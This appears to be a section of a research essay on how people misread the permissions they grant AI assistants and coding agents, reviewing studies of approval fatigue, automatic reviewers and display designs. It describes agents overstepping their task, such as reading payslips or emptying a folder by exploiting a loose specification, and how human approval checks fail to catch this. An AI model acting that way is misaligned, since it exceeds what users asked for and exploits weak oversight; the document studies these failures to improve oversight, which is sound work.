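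An executive at Meta said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". This is P2 in the designer's defence, that the settings permitted the messages. Robb did not dispute that, but had expected permission to answer enquiries to be separate from permission to invite a buyer over, and thought Muse would ask again before accepting an offer or arranging a visit. EconoTimes reports, citing Robb, that Meta intends to make the Marketplace prompt clearer.

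## How approvers misread the permissions they grant

Matt Robb knew what "Allow Always" meant, but not how much it covered. Premise P1 of the designer's defence, that the approver understood what they were approving, was therefore true only of the prompt's wording.

An approver can misread a permission in at least four ways. Suppose a worker asks an AI assistant to send some receipts and tidy a folder, and it asks her, "Allow access to /finance?" She might click "Allow" without reading the question. She might read it but think "access" only means looking at files, when it also lets the assistant change them. She might understand the words but forget that the payslips are in that folder. Or the assistant might ask a more exact question, "Open your July payslip to find your staff number?", and she might understand it and agree because it seems reasonable, without noticing that it goes beyond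 what she asked for.

### Android's lists and questions

The early evidence comes from phones. In 2011, Android listed the permissions an app requested on the last screen before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others choose and install an app in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Of the laboratory group, 42% did not know that Android had permissions.

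The online survey also tested comprehension by showing each person three permission warnings, drawn at random from eleven, and asking what each would let an app do. Some wrong options were close to the right answer, such as editing a calendar when the permission only covered reading it. Only 3% of respondents got all three right, but this is a strict test, since someone who gets each question right 31% of the time would get all three right about 3% of the time. The results were better in the laboratory interviews, where Felt and colleagues judged that 24% of participants had a competent though imperfect understanding, and 20% could describe in detail a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions.

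The researchers themselves had misjudged one permission. When they wrote the quiz, they believed the camera permission let an app take new photos and videos but not access existing ones. They later discovered that every Android app could view and edit the photo library without any permission, so all four options were correct. A user could therefore have read the camera warning correctly and still been wrong about what the app could do with their photos.

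In 2015 Android began asking for permissions while people used an app, as iPhones already did. People could now refuse one request and keep the app, and a request in the middle of the screen is hard to miss. But each request covers a group of permissions. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an app that asks to "make and manage phone calls". Agreeing also lets the app read the phone's unique identification number, and the wording is the same whether the app is requesting access to the number or to calls.

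Shen and colleagues showed survey respondents such requests for four groups of permissions and asked what the app could do if they agreed. Only 6.1% correctly identified the scope of all four groups. That is about the share expected if respondents had a 50% chance of getting each group right, so they may have understood a fair amount, but a person who is right half the time is a poor judge of access to private data. The researchers also found that 38.3% of 180 Android users expected certain older apps to ask for permission during use. Those apps received all their permissions at installation and would not ask later, and 61.8% of the 4,636 phones in another part of the research had at least one of them. A Claude user could make a similar mistake by seeing "Needs approval" and expecting to be asked about every email draft.

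Phone users distinguish between permission requests. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of Users Behaviors, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days and found them more than twice as likely to refuse a request they had not expected. But users need to refuse an unwanted request when it appears, because many never reconsider what they have granted. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 57.9% of the app users surveyed had never withdrawn a permission, because they saw no reason to, did not know how, or had never thought of it.

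### Requests that hide their reach

Coding agents often ask for permission to run a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that these prompts show the command but not its effects on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine to a programmer, but it runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains, so a person can understand every part of the request without knowing what they are about to allow. Uninformative prompts like this played a part in 31 of the 290 reports about agents and files that the paper analyses.

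Approvers can overlook even more when they grant standing rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic regards the two as practically equivalent, because a Python program can delete or upload files as easily as any other command can. Someone who writes a rule allowing Python may be thinking only of the tests they run twenty times a day. Others surely understood how much they were allowing and wanted the prompts to stop, but the settings don't distinguish between these users.

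People also tend to assume that a system needs what it requests. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could share with tools such as a travel-booking service. A quarter of the questions included data that the task did not require, and the researchers warned participants to look out for this.

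Participants shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. Mistakes about need explain much of the oversharing, though people also shared a lot of data they knew the task didn't require. They were more guarded with data that sounded sensitive. They often withheld Social Security numbers even when the task required them, but overshared the name of their online workspace in 89% of cases. The participants risked none of their own data, and the researchers decided what each task needed, which is seldom as clear outside a study.

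The Toronto patients who thought they could join a study because someone had given them its consent form may have reasoned the same way. A worker who sees a request for /finance has even more reason to think like this, since she doesn't know where the assistant looks for an accountant's address and the assistant presumably has that information.

### Getting used to the question

After 18 interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true figure is higher because the answers were self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring".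 Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

These practitioners also described sensible ways to decide which requests to check closely. About three quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request surprised them. Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access. That is reasonable for program code, but it would let an assistant open the payslips. Most respondents also said they would never grant access to sensitive data, which would protect the payslips if the worker remembered they were in /finance.

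Approval under these conditions is doubtful evidence of what someone will want in future. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, which is a problem for software that learns from past clicks. Wu, Yang and colleagues trained a system that predicted their participants' choices with 85.1% accuracy, but a system that predicts people's choices accurately can also repeat their mistakes.

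*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven kinds of action. It found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. Developers were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other secrets, but 21% often approved even those requests without close review. The figure was 36% for access to the internet and outside services.

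Developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not much more careful when approving actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving a command requires predicting its effects in the middle of other work, and some of those effects will never appear in the code, whereas a reviewer can come back to finished code. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This association remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

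The developers may have had good reasons to approve quickly. Doing so makes sense for a familiar, harmless command, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, which might catch some mistakes they let through at the prompt. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, bots and people who answered too fast.

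Records of repeated decisions give a better view of change over time. On GitHub, a pull request is a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before it becomes part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. Reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. The average number of line-by-line comments fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of their reviews and the latest tenth.

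Yu and colleagues think habituation, where people inspect less closely after many uneventful reviews, fits this pattern best. They also consider that reviewers may have learned that the agents deserved more trust, or that growing backlogs may have pushed them towards approval. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. But the same pattern would appear if the agents' code had improved, and the researchers had no measure of its quality. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to write about. Reviewers were not approving by reflex either, since they approved only 42.4% of the time even in the latest tenth.

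### What a 97% approval rate can mean

People approve almost all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of them. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users of Amazon's agent Kiro approved 97.1% over one week, and that in 13.4% of sessions users had turned approvals off from the start. Both companies published these numbers while introducing an automatic reviewer to replace most of the prompts, and both suggested that users were no longer really reviewing the prompts they approved.

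However, a perfectly careful approver would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The share of requests an approver refuses depends on the share that are bad (b), the share of bad ones the approver catches (c), and the share of good ones the approver refuses by mistake (m).

refused = b × c + (1 − b) × m

Very different approvers can refuse the same number of requests. Each approver in the table refuses 30 out of 1,000. The numbers are invented, except that the inattentive approver catches about as many bad requests as the testers did in an Anthropic experiment.

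| Approver | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with an agent that rarely errs | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive | 100 | 14 | 16 | 86 |
| Refuses at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 97 |

To test whether approvers would stop a request known to be bad, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

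The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The human testers had stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so also asking them would have added little protection.

This is good evidence that people can approve an action despite a clear warning sign, much as readers of formal specifications tended to judge bad ones valid, but it is poor evidence of how often they do so in their own work. The testers were not working on their own projects, and they might have cared less about files in a test environment than about their own. They knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful or more eager to finish. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests fatigue, but people who reach their fiftieth prompt may also be those who click fastest. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it was about to make the automatic reviewer the default.

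Its data from real sessions give some reason to doubt that all the approved requests were harmless. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Flagged sessions are unusual, and an AI model judged the harm, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary work.

Several kinds of evidence would settle the question better than an approval rate. Researchers could plant bad requests in people's real work, with the effects disabled, and randomly vary how many prompts come before them. If people refuse bad requests much more often than good ones, they must be paying some attention, and if the gap narrows as prompts accumulate, they are getting tired. Researchers could also show people a list of what they approved and ask which actions they regret. A high approval rate with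 few regrets would suggest that most of the prompts were unnecessary.

### Why people reject plans

Before starting a task, Claude Code can present a plan for the user to approve. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so people who approve almost every permission prompt are apparently still willing to reject a plan.

An obvious explanation for the contrast is that a plan describes what the agent will try to achieve, which the user can compare with what they wanted, while a prompt shows only one command, often without its purpose. The reasons developers give for interrupting their agents fit this explanation. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% had done so because it was about to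 run a risky or destructive command. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they did much of their oversight before the agent started, when they set limits and worked out a plan with it.

But the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't prove that people read plans more closely. A plan contains many steps, and one objection is enough to reject it. If users objected to each step 3% of the time, and their objections were independent, they would reject a plan of 16 steps 39% of the time:

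1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

Rejecting a plan also does little harm, since the agent can revise it before any work is lost, and many rejections may just be requests for a better approach. The figures don't show that users reject the right plans. An approver could reject two versions of a plan over a folder's name, then accept a third that deletes the folder's contents. But the rejections do show that users will say no to Claude Code when they have something to disagree with, so a general reluctance to refuse can't explain the 97%.

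### Eighteen actions in one day

An approver can understand a request's words and scope and still let the assistant stray from the task. In the fullest study of this, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day in August 2026. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in a plain sentence so that participants had no commands to decipher. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task the person had assigned.

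Yan compared three designs. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, an AI model handled the actions it judged to fit the request and passed the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group began by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and looking at private information.

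| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the participant had to decide | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The required actions mostly went ahead under all three designs. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably reduce the time people spent.

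The rules mostly failed by leaving decisions to the participants, not by being too permissive. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133 of them, which made up most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

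If these participants had approved prompts at the same rate as the group that decided everything case by case, their rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than that group did. An "ask" rule therefore blocks only what the user refuses when prompted. ConLeash, from Li and colleagues, also depends on the user's answer whenever an action crosses a boundary.

The drawback of "ask" is clearest in the private information category. Both actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Ten people chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". Of those who chose "ask", 15 then let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages. They did not know what would come up that day, so leaving the decision for later was reasonable at the time.

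It is unclear why people who wrote rules approved more. Selection may explain part of the difference, because anyone who had written "never" saw no prompts in that category, which left the more permissive people to answer them. But it can't explain all of it. Even counting all 245 actions, including those the rules blocked, 60% of overreach went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that approved each action. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already set their limits, but Yan did not test this.

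The experiment has other weaknesses. It covered one scripted day with no real money or data at stake, and the four categories were coarse. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing rules. Yan assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited more people for the standing-rules group only. Among the 94 participants originally recruited, the gap between the standing-rules group and the group that approved each action was wider, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of those participants had written rules.

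The group that decided every action was clearly not clicking at random, since it allowed 94% of the required actions and stopped 60% of the overreach. Anthropic's testers had stopped 14% of the dangerous commands. The comparison is loose, because Yan's participants saw 18 plain sentences, more than a third of which described overreach, while each tester had to spot a single bad command among routine prompts. Still, it suggests that people can do much better than the testers did when they understand the requests and don't have too many.

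### Whether approved overreach is a mistake

Some of Yan's overreach would ordinarily be called helpfulness. The most popular of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm the flight. In the case-by-case group, 88% approved it, as did everyone whose own rules triggered a prompt for it. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32% in the case-by-case group, 40% with automatic review and 61% with standing rules, so the gap doesn't depend on it. But some participants may have been glad of the $12 travel insurance too. Someone who understands such an offer and accepts it has given a new instruction. The designer can then fairly say that person approved the action, but no one could say the same about the empty folder.

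Participants' earlier answers are better evidence that some of the approvals were mistakes. Before the day began, Yan asked them about similar actions. One question described an assistant that looks through the user's financial accounts, "which you didn't ask it to open". In the standing-rules group, "ask" rules later prompted participants 56 times about overreach they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out. Participants approved it 24 times, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once.

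The wording may have contributed. The earlier question reminded people that they had not requested the action, while the prompt during the day just said "Read your recent bank transactions". Without that reminder, participants had to remember the task and compare the action with it themselves. But they might also have changed their minds after seeing the particular case, and Yan's study can't distinguish that from forgetting.

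The worker would face the same difficulty with "Open your July payslip to find your staff number?" The question is clear and the reason is plausible. If she agrees, P1 is true of that action. She could then approve a message to a colleague about missing tickets and a new folder for the payslips, each for an equally good reason. The assistant would then have done a good deal that she never set out to have done, without ever asking her whether she wanted all of it. She might not feel that anything had gone wrong. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including the one that let through the most overreach.

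## Showing approvers the consequences

Because people can feel in control and still approve overreach, a designer can't judge an approval screen by how confident its users feel. A faithful display is an approval screen from which the approver can correctly tell what a system will and will not do, and which matches what the system then carries out. Keeping that match is a separate engineering problem. Before the approver clicks anything, the display has to meet three conditions:

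- **Truth:** everything on it is correct.
- **Completeness:** it leaves out nothing the approver would object to.
- **Predictability:** the approver can use it to work out what the system would do in cases it doesn't mention.

The question "Allow access to /finance?" is accurate but incomplete, because it doesn't mention the worker's payslips, which she would object to the assistant opening. Even if a longer question mentioned them, she might still be unable to predict whether the assistant would open a folder of sick notes that a colleague adds tomorrow.

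Each condition needs its own test. Engineers can check truth against the system's settings without involving users. To check completeness, they have to show people what the screen left out and count the objections. To check predictability, they have to quiz people on new cases, much as a teach-back conversation checks whether a patient has understood a clinical trial.

### Why the screen can't list everything

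Suppose /finance/travel contains 40 files: 12 documents in single copies and 14 in two identical copies each. The assistant can satisfy clause (b), that no two files are identical, in many ways. Each single file can stay or go, which gives two options. Each pair can lose its first copy, its second copy or both, which gives three. The number of possible results is:

2¹² × 3¹⁴ ≈ 19.6 billion

Only 2¹⁴ (16,384) of these, about one in 1.2 million, keep at least one copy of every document. No screen could list them all, and a summary such as "some files will be deleted" would describe both the good results and the disasters.

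A list can be short enough to print and still be too long to help, as the experiment with shorter consent forms suggested, so a designer has to choose what to show.

To be complete, the screen needs to show only the consequences the worker would object to, but the designer can't know which those are until she has seen them, so the designer has to guess what she cares about. It is safe to guess that almost anyone wants to know when a system will destroy originals or read about their pay. Yan's four categories of spending, sending, deleting and looking at private information are a guess of this kind, but they wouldn't single out the spare copy of the worker's signed form, which matters only to her. If the assistant chooses what to show, it may also leave out the consequences it failed to consider when it drafted the clauses.

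### A table of what the rules add up to

Rules can mislead even when each one is displayed correctly. *Expandable Grids*, a page from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, gives an example from Windows XP. The permissions listed for a user called wesley allow him to read a file but not to change it, yet he can change it because he belongs to a group that can. Readers have to combine the two rules themselves, and many people in user studies got it wrong.

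Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2008), in *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies*, replaced the list of rules with a table of effective permissions. Files and folders run down the side, and users and groups run across the top. Each cell contains four small squares, for reading, writing, running and deleting. Green means allowed, red means denied, and yellow means the permission varies within the folder or group. In a test with 36 people, participants did much better with the grid than with the Windows screen. Endert (2009), in the lecture slides *Visualization*, describes the participants as engineering undergraduates. Nobody using the Windows screen succeeded at some kinds of task, but on others the results for the two were about equal.

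The version with the grid also settled conflicts between rules differently, by applying the newest rule (Bauer, 2009, *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep*). The team ran another experiment to separate the effects of the two changes (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009, *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*). They asked 54 students to manage permissions on the file server of an imaginary music department, with about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders.

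| Screen | How the system settles conflicts | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Windows method | 33.3% |
| Grid | Windows method | 41.7% |
| Grid | The more specific rule wins | 70.4% |

The grid alone added about 8 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 18 people in each group. Changing the rules added nearly 29 points.

One task shows why. A teaching assistant called Jana needed access to a file, but she belonged to one group that was allowed to open it and another that was not. Under the Windows method, the second group's ban applies even if someone gives Jana permission personally. Students using the Windows screen often added that permission and assumed they had finished. Students using the grid could see that Jana's square was red, but it stayed red when they clicked it because the group's ban still applied. Only 11% of them solved the problem, compared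 with 44% of those using the Windows screen. When the more specific rule overrode the group's ban, clicking turned the square green and 89% succeeded.

In a different task, students had to stop a former head teaching assistant from opening anything in an administrative folder. A leftover group permission still gave him access to one file of grades. When both groups worked under the Windows method, seven of the 18 grid users got this right, and none of the 18 using the Windows screen did. So an accurate picture of the result can help people notice a problem, but they also need rules simple enough that they can predict what a correction will do.

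The overall score may understate how much a grid would help an approver, because she mostly has to notice problems and can often leave the correction to the system. However, Reeder and colleagues tested people who were changing permissions to meet a stated goal, while an approver would have to find the unwanted permission without being given a goal.

For her assistant, a table of effective permissions might look like this:

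| Folder | Read | Delete | Attach to an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| /finance/travel | Yes | Yes | Yes, to anyone |
| /finance/payslips | Yes | No | Yes, to anyone |
| /finance/contacts | Yes | No | Yes, to anyone |

She no longer has to remember that the payslips are inside /finance. She can also see from the last column that the permission to send mail doesn't name a recipient, which she couldn't have learned from either clause. But if the screen shows only one row for /finance, she won't see the payslips. With hundreds of folders, someone has to decide which rows to open first, and that requires the same guess about what matters to her.

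The table doesn't show the empty folder, because "Yes" under "Delete" is true whether the assistant removes 14 spare copies or all 40 files.

### What a change newly allows

People often approve a change to permissions they have already given. If the assistant can read /finance/travel and now requests /finance, the worker mainly needs to know what the new permission adds. Margrave, a tool that Kathi Fisler, Shriram Krishnamurthi and colleagues presented in 2005, works this out for access policies. It treats a policy as a function that takes a request, such as "the assistant wants to read the July payslip", and returns a decision. It then finds the requests on which the old and new policies disagree. The ones that matter most to an approver are:

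newly allowed = allowed by the new policy and not allowed by the old one

This comparison depends on what the policies do, not how they are worded. The result is empty for a long rewrite that changes no decisions, but it can be long when someone only deletes "/travel" from the end of a line. The worker also doesn't have to say beforehand what she is worried about. An ordinary check tests only the properties an engineer has stated, and nobody had thought to state one about payslips.

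The comparison's usefulness depends on its starting point. If the worker's access grant for her tax return, which covered all of /finance, is still active, the new request adds nothing. The list of changes is then accurate but empty, even though the payslips are still accessible. Comparing the new policy with the last one suits an approver who understood the last one. For anyone else, it would be safer to compare the new policy with no access at all, or with the least access the task requires.

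How people interpret such results is also less clear than how to compute them. *Visualization for Access Control Policy Analysis Results Using Multi-level Grids* notes that researchers had developed several ways to analyse policies and changes to them, but had paid little attention to presenting and interpreting the results. It proposes another grid for displaying them.

### Examples that separate the readings

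A table of permissions lists only what the assistant may touch. The worker has to see a result to discover the empty folder, and it is hard to choose which of the 19.6 billion results to show her.

TiCoder chooses examples on which rival readings of a request disagree. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, illustrate it with a function that should accept lowercase sequences joined with an underscore. It is unclear whether "aa_bb_cc" should pass, since it joins three sequences. TiCoder has a language model write a number of candidate programs and a number of tests, and runs every test on every program. It then shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, using this score:

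score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

TiCoder scores a test 1 if half the programs pass it and 0 if they all do. The user says whether the test is right, wrong or outside what the function should handle. TiCoder then discards the programs that don't match the answer and asks about another test.

In a study of 15 programmers, those using TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge AI-generated code correctly, and reported less mental effort. Lahiri, who also worked on TiCoder, puts the improvement at 40% to 84%. This is one of the largest gains for any approval display, but the study was very small. Part of the gain may also come from TiCoder discarding some programs, which gave people a better set to judge as well as more information about them.

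Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on a larger scale by simulating the user. Across four language models and two collections of tasks, the share of correct first-choice programs rose by about 46 percentage points on average within five questions. The simulated user took its answers from a correct solution and never made a mistake, so this figure measures how much correct answers help but not how often people give them.

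The score favors questions that narrow down the candidates quickly, regardless of how much harm a wrong reading would do. Suppose TiCoder's method produced 20 plans for tidying the worker's folder. If 12 keep the older copy of each duplicate and eight keep the newer one, a question about which copy to keep scores 8/12, or about 0.67. If one plan would empty the folder, a question about that scores 1/19, or about 0.05, and the worker may never see it. If none of the plans would, the question scores 0. A better rule for an approver would give more weight to readings that do damage she can't undo.

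Another reason the empty folder might not come up is that TiCoder's candidates are programs a language model is likely to write, whereas specification gaming can exploit anything the text allows, however unlikely. A model-finder takes a formal description and looks for any example that satisfies it, likely or not. Danas, Nelson and colleagues point out that the choice of examples is usually an arbitrary result of how the software searches, so researchers have proposed more principled choices, such as the smallest example. A mathematically principled choice won't necessarily help a reader, but seeing the smallest example first would help the worker a great deal, because the smallest folder in which no two files are identical is an empty one.

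She might then see these two results on the approval screen, with a note that the text allows both:

- The accountant has the receipts. The folder holds 26 files, one copy of each document.
- The accountant has the receipts. The folder is empty.

She would need no training to reject the empty folder, and the assistant could add "one copy of every document remains" to clause (b). The examples show bad outcomes that the text permits, which readers of formal specifications tended not to look for.

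Allowed examples can reveal that the text is too loose, but it also helps to show forbidden ones, in case the text is too strict. Model-finders conventionally show one satisfying example at a time. *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) draws on cognitive science to reconsider this, and its subtitle refers to "the positive value of negative information". A near miss, which breaks the specification in only one respect, shows the reader where its limits lie. The worker's screen could add a folder in which one document still has two copies, marked as forbidden by the text. If that document is her signed form, she will see that the corrected clause is still too strict.

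People are unlikely to supply such examples themselves. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023), participants taught a program a text pattern by giving it examples. They generally started with text that fitted the pattern and gave counterexamples only after many fitting ones. They seemed to find counterexamples harder to think of, though six of the 15 people in one group who couldn't give any wished they could. In the robot experiment, making people draw their own routes also didn't significantly improve their judgement. It seems better for software to produce the examples and for people to judge them. Similarly, Siu and colleagues advise showing specifications alongside examples of what follows from them. They also suggest letting people choose the valid specification from several, so that people don't start from a single one and look for reasons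 to accept it.

Neither result on the worker's screen shows access to the payslips, because opening a file doesn't change the folders. A display that shows only the final state will miss any harm that doesn't change it. The permissions table covers the payslips but not the empty folder, so the worker needs both the table and the results.

### What someone could learn from the files

A row saying the payslips are readable is accurate but may not mean much to a person in a hurry. In *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart*, Harkous, Rahman and colleagues (2016) tried to make data access more vivid by showing people what an app could find out about them.

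They first reviewed 100 apps that work with files stored in Google Drive and judged that 64 requested more access than they needed. A PDF converter, for example, might have access to a user's music library as well as the document it was converting. In most cases Google already offered a narrower permission that would have been enough.

They then asked 210 people whether they would be likely to install a series of apps, showing each person one of four kinds of permission screen:

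| Screen | Times people accepted the permissions |
|---|---|
| Google's existing permission list | 39% |
| The same list with unnecessary permissions marked | 42% |
| Marked list plus a sample of the person's own data, such as a photo or an excerpt from a document | 23% |
| Marked list plus an inference from the data, such as the people the person works with most | 16% |

Marking the unnecessary permissions made no detectable difference. This is surprising, since the marks gave people the fact they needed to decide, but it fits the finding that people shared a good deal of data with an imaginary assistant even when they knew the task didn't require it. The screens that worked showed people their own material, and inferences about their relationships with others worked best. People accepted 8% of the time when the screen paired the faces that appeared most often in their photos with the things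 that appeared alongside them, and 21% of the time when it showed one of their photos.

However, the experiment measured only whether participants were willing to accept the apps, and didn't ask them what the apps could do. Every app also requested some unnecessary permission, so a screen that frightened people into refusing everything would have got a perfect score. To show that a display improves judgement, Harkous and colleagues would have needed to include apps that requested only what they needed and check that people still accepted those. Participants had also signed up through a website about protecting privacy, so they may have cared about privacy more than most people.

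A display like this can be true and still push the approver towards one answer, because the designer chooses which inference to show. That may be acceptable when the app asks for too much. An excerpt from the worker's July payslip on the approval screen would be hard to overlook, and it is relevant because she wouldn't want the assistant to read the payslip. The screen could also show an alarming but equally true inference from her travel receipts, such as where she slept every night in August. But the assistant needs access to the receipts to send them, and the warning might lead her to refuse an errand she wants done.

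An approval can affect people who never see the approval screen. Harkous and Aberer (2017), in *If You Can't Beat them, Join them*, note that giving an app access to shared files also exposes the user's collaborators. They propose showing users which companies can already see their files, including through collaborators, so that users can choose an app from one of those companies instead of giving another company access. In an experiment with 141 people, this made participants significantly more likely to choose the app that added the least exposure. The worker's folder also contains her colleagues' receipts, so a display that shows everything she would object to may still omit things her colleagues would object to.

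### Drawing, questioning and testing

All of these displays are meant to reveal conflicts with what the approver wants, which assumes that the approver already knows what that is. In *Sketch-Based Access Control*, Monteiro and Das (2026) assume instead that people work out what they want while specifying it. Their system has three stages.

1. **Specify.** The user draws who should have access to what, with arrows, labels or any other marks, and can add conditions such as times of day.
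2. **Analyse.** A language model turns the drawing into rules and points out risks, ambiguities and conflicts. Each one links back to the part of the drawing it came from.
3. **Test.** The system describes short situations near the limits of the rules, such as a guest trying to use the front camera at 11 p.m., and says what the rules would do.

To choose the situations, a language model first breaks each rule into factors, such as the person and the time, and proposes values that are just inside the limit, just outside it, well outside it, or unclear. An ordinary algorithm then combines these values into cases and gives priority to those that are close to a limit, might involve a conflict, or differ from the cases already picked. The language model then writes up the selected cases as stories.

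The system judges risk using contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It checks whether a flow of information is appropriate to the setting and to the roles of the people in it. The system's guess about what the user cares about is then explicit and based on social norms. In the receipts example, the system could well flag a payslip being sent to an outside accountant, even though no one had mentioned payslips. It would be less likely to flag a problem with the signed form, because there is no general norm of keeping two copies.

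Fourteen people tried the system on situations from their own lives, mostly involving devices in homes and offices. Eleven expressed preferences beyond those they had written down beforehand. One had given "friends" access and, after reading about a friend of a friend, narrowed the rule to a list of approved friends. Another added an exception after reading about a guest who needed the Wi-Fi a minute before the permitted time. Five made no changes in the test stage because the situations confirmed what they wanted. Participants rated how well each final rule matched their intent at an average of 4.85 out of 5.

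The ratings are weak evidence that the rules were right. Monteiro and Das had no comparison group and no software to enforce the rules, so nobody found out whether the rules would have behaved as participants expected. Five of the 14 participants had also reversed or replaced a preference. They may have discovered what they really wanted or adopted the system's suggestions, and either would lead to a high rating. Participants later included many of the refinements when they wrote down their preferences from memory, which shows that they had accepted the refinements but not whether these came from them or the system.

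The method also takes time. Each session lasted about an hour, including questionnaires and an interview, and covered at most two devices and two groups of people. Yan's participants spent about two minutes on a day of approvals. An hour might be reasonable for a standing rule that applies for years, but the worker could have sent the receipts herself in less time. One participant suggested using the system for AI agents' permissions, which Monteiro and Das leave for future research.

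### Translating back into plain language

An approver who can't read a formula could read an English translation of it. In back-translation, a language model turns the finished specification back into ordinary language, and the approver compares the result with what she had in mind.

Translating a formal specification into plain English can go wrong in two ways. Lahiri's specification for the elements that two lists share is flawed because an empty list satisfies it. One translation might be "The result contains the elements that both lists share." This sounds right because it repeats the request, but it doesn't match the formula and hides the mistake. A stricter translation would be "Everything in the result is in both lists, and nothing appears twice." This is accurate, but the reader still has to realise that an empty list fits.

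A translator that has seen the original request is more likely to produce the looser translation, because it can fill gaps in the formula from the request. A designer can reduce this risk by giving the translator only the formula. Software could then turn the English back into a formula and check whether it is equivalent to the original. A mismatch would show that something changed in translation. If the formulas match, the English preserved the original's meaning, though the approver could still misread it.

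The protection a translation gives depends on how often it hides an error and how often readers catch the errors it leaves visible. Suppose 100 of 1,000 specifications are wrong and the translation hides the error in half of them. A reader who rejects every specification with a visible error and accepts the rest would still approve 50 wrong specifications along with the 900 right ones.

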